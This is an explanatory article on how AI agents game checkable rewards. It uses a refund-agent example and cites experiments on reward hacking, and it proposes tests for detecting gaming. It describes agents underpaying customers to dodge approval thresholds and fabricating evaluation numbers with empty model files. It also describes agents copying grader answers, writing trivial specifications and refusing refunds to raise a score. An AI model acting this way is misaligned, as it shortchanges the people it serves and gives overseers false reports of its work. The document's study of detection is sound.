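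Agents can also game approval thresholds. Suppose a supervisor has to approve any refund that would leave less than $50 of the budget, and the agent loses reward while it waits. In the refund run, paying $290 for order B would leave $30. The agent could avoid the approval by paying $270, which leaves exactly $50 but gives the customer $20 too little. The company can reduce this incentive by not penalizing the wait for approval and by sending a random sample of other refunds to the supervisor. It should also compare each payment with the amount owed.

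When a reward uses only the smallest margin, an agent can raise its score by increasing that margin while reducing the others. The refund run's joint score is 0.06, which comes from R1. If the agent spent $20 less but refunded a 27-day-old order instead of the 20-day-old one, the score would rise to 0.10, while R2's margin would fall from 10 days to 3. Storing every margin and setting a floor for each would keep this change from going unnoticed.

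Rules that the reward doesn't cover are even more vulnerable, because an agent can break them without losing reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reproduces this problem in a small task. A language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the verifier checks only the last pair. An answer with only the last pair right therefore earns the same reward as a fully correct answer.

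Finally, an agent can choose words that raise a labeller's score. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a message told the customer about a refund, and the margin is this probability minus 0.6. "This message confirms your refund notification" might score 0.95, while a plain statement of the order and amount scores 0.80. The first message has the larger margin but contains less information. The labelling function could instead require an order number and an amount that match the payment record. Evaluators should also use a labeller that was not used in training and have people read a sample of the messages.

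### Experiments with checkable rewards

The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026). Models read descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and had to find a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak verifier checked only whether the answer labelled each train correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains would pass. A strict verifier renamed the trains and cars before checking, so a list of the old names failed while a real rule still worked.

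Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with a weak verifier and one with a strict verifier, and scored both copies with both verifiers. For the copy trained on the weak verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the weak verifier's score was about 3.5 points higher than the strict verifier's on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained on the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the verifier differed, this is good evidence that the weak one caused the gaming, but they trained only once with each verifier, on one kind of puzzle.

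In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of simple grid games. The models received a visible reward, while a hidden score measured what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles and is supposed to complete laps. The models instead learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward reached about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

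The untrained models did poorly on both measures and showed no such gap, so the gap appeared during training. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the verifier experiment's because no copy of the model was trained on a corrected reward. In further tests on other games, rewarding individual steps more precisely and prompting the models to explore didn't solve the problem.

The evidence from agents that use tools is closer to the refund example but less able to establish a cause. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as analyzing logs and building data pipelines. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the submission checker and saw that it looked only for a model file and a report containing three numbers. It then made up plausible numbers and saved an empty model file.

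Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may have quite different rates.

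Thaman scored exploits separately from task success, which matters because some exploits produced correct results. For example, o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the right answers from it. A check of the final output would have passed this run, just as it passes a latent failure.

The same study provides some evidence that repairs work. Stricter output checks, explicit verification of steps, randomized intermediate outputs and less access to files reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. However, the repairs were made to the environment after the models had been trained, so the results don't show what the models would have learned with the repairs in place during training.

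Nobody appears to have trained a tool-using language-model agent on signed margins and then looked for gaming. In the nearest experiment, *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to fly a simulated drone from camera images, an English instruction and a temporal rule. It used margins to select pairs of similar flights, one that clearly kept the rule and one that clearly broke it, then trained the model to prefer the flight that kept the rule.

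The share of flights that satisfied the rule was 25 to 41 percentage points higher than with the original model, which could not read the rules. Success at the English task fell by at most 1.8 points, so the drone wasn't keeping the rules simply by not flying. But the researchers measured improvement with the same kind of formula they had used in training, so their measure wouldn't reveal whether a formula failed to capture its purpose.

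### What a formal reward guarantees

Some researchers have proposed temporal logic as a solution to reward hacking. Li and colleagues discuss an office-cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it cleans up a mess, so it may learn to make messes first. They attribute this to rewards that don't capture what the designer wants, and propose writing the task as a formula. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) adds that a positive margin guarantees that the run satisfies the formula.

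This is an advantage over a weighted sum of distances, which can rise even as a robot hits an obstacle. But the guarantee covers only the written rule. For example, a robot that makes messes and then cleans them up satisfies the precise formula "The robot cleans up every mess." Adding "the robot never makes a mess" closes this loophole, but someone has to notice it first. The guarantee also depends on accurate labels, and it applies to each run separately, while training usually maximizes an average over runs.

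Formal proofs offer a stronger guarantee than margins do, but they have the same limitation. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. The average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, but some of the gain came from weak specifications.

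In one task, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program always returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the program just called it. Both proofs were valid. Tan examined only five prompts by hand, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. He then selected tasks with more faithful specifications and trained again. The average reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. But the new tasks were also harder, so the lower scores don't measure the effect of the loopholes alone.

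Gaming is even easier when a model writes its own specification. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a model that exploited its verification reward by writing specifications that were trivial to satisfy. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that verification then certifies only what the model stated in its specification. A company that trains an agent on margins should therefore not let the same agent write or translate the rules.

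A weaker argument for formal rewards is still reasonable. A reviewer can read a formula, look for missing conditions and work out its margin by hand, but can't do any of this with a neural network that scores behavior. Loopholes in a formula are therefore easier to find and repair, though an agent may still learn to exploit one during training before anyone finds it.

### Testing a trained agent

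A good test would follow the design of Helff and colleagues and train several copies of the same model on the same simulated refund tasks. One copy would be rewarded only for completing tasks. A second would also be rewarded for its margins, measured with the flawed rules, which apply to each session separately and accept any message as a notification. A third would be rewarded in the same way as the second, but with repaired rules that total spending for each customer and require notifications to state the correct amount. If gaming appeared mainly in the second copy, the flawed rules would be the likely cause.

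Each reward needs several training runs with different random seeds. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, two of three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model reached a hidden score of about 10 while the third stalled, so a single run could easily mislead.

The researchers would test every copy before and after training on tasks it had not seen, and record four kinds of results:

- the margins used in the reward;
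- margins on held-out rules, which express the same purpose in a different way and play no part in training;
- independent state checks, which compare the payment database and the customer's inbox with what should have happened;
- task success, including whether customers received everything they were owed.

For example, if the reward applies R1 to each session, a held-out rule could limit refunds to the same customer over 30 days. An agent that learned to split payments would improve its margin on R1 but not on the held-out rule. Likewise, the inbox would show whether an early notification stated the amount of the refund.

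| Margins used in the reward | Held-out rules and state checks | Task success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | Improve | Steady or better | The agent became safer by these measures |
| Improve | No change or worse | Steady | Gaming through the scope, labels or missing rules |
| Improve | Improve | Worse | Refusing legitimate requests or doing too little |
| No change | No change | Better | The margin reward had little effect |

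These are starting points for an investigation, because a held-out rule can have its own loophole and an agent may get worse at its tasks for reasons unrelated to refusal. The researchers should read a sample of runs from each group without knowing which reward produced them.

Easy tasks could make the agent look better than it is. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that, for most of the models and environments it covers, hacking became more frequent as tasks got harder. Thaman found that all 13 models had higher exploit rates on harder versions of the tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rising from 0% to 1.8%. The refund tests should therefore include long complaints with several orders, missing records and customers who are owed almost the whole budget.

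*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers reporting reward hacking state how many independent runs they did, whether the model could inspect the scoring code, and how they decided what counted as an exploit. They should also report whether the behavior continues after they close the loophole. In the refund study, researchers could switch the monitor from session totals to customer totals and, without further training, see whether the agent stops splitting payments. If the splitting continues, training may have created a habit that a corrected monitor can detect but not remove.

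### Excess mass just above a threshold

Gaming can also show up in the distribution of margins. If an agent learns to stay just outside the range that triggers an alarm, its margins will cluster there. Economists look for similar clusters, called bunching, in incomes near tax thresholds.

Suppose a company requires approval for refunds that leave less than $50, and it tests an agent on the same 1,000 tasks before and after training. The results in the table are invented.

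| Final R1 margin | Runs before training | Runs after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below $0 | 20 | 10 |
| $0 to $39.99 | 130 | 40 |
| $40 to $49.99 | 38 | 8 |
| $50 to $59.99 | 40 | 110 |
| $60 to $99.99 | 160 | 165 |
| $100 or more | 612 | 667 |

Violations fell by half, and far fewer runs needed approval. But the number of runs with a margin from $50 to $59.99 rose from 40 to 110. After training, the range from $60 to $99.99 has about 41 runs per $10, which also suggests that about 40 runs would be normal from $50 to $59.99. Both comparisons give an excess of about 70 runs, or 7% of the total.

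If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the increase would be about 4.7 to 9.3 percentage points. If there are several attempts at each task, the researchers should resample whole tasks to calculate the interval. They should also choose the threshold and the width of the range in advance, because anyone who searches through many ranges will eventually find a cluster by chance.

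A cluster isn't proof of gaming, because many products might have prices that happen to leave about $50, or the agent might have learned to offer customers an exchange they liked better than a refund. The reward can also create a cluster by design. If a bonus stops growing once the margin reaches $100, an agent has little reason to go much further, so its margins should cluster just above $100.

To help separate these explanations, the researchers could train another copy of the agent with an approval threshold of $80. If the cluster moves to just above $80, the agent is responding to the threshold. If it stays just above $50, prices or some other feature of the tasks is a more likely cause.

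They would then need to check what happened to the customers. If the agent paid customers less than the company owed them in 65 of the 110 runs in the cluster, compared with 2 of the 40 before training, it was gaming the margin. If every customer received the full amount or freely chose an alternative, the agent may have found better ways to stay within the budget.

Some kinds of gaming don't produce a cluster at the alarm threshold. An agent that refuses refunds will have more R1 margins near $500, and one that sends empty notifications immediately will have R3 margins close to 60 minutes. An agent that makes lookups but ignores the results may not change either distribution. To detect this, testers have to change the lookup result and see whether the agent's decision changes.
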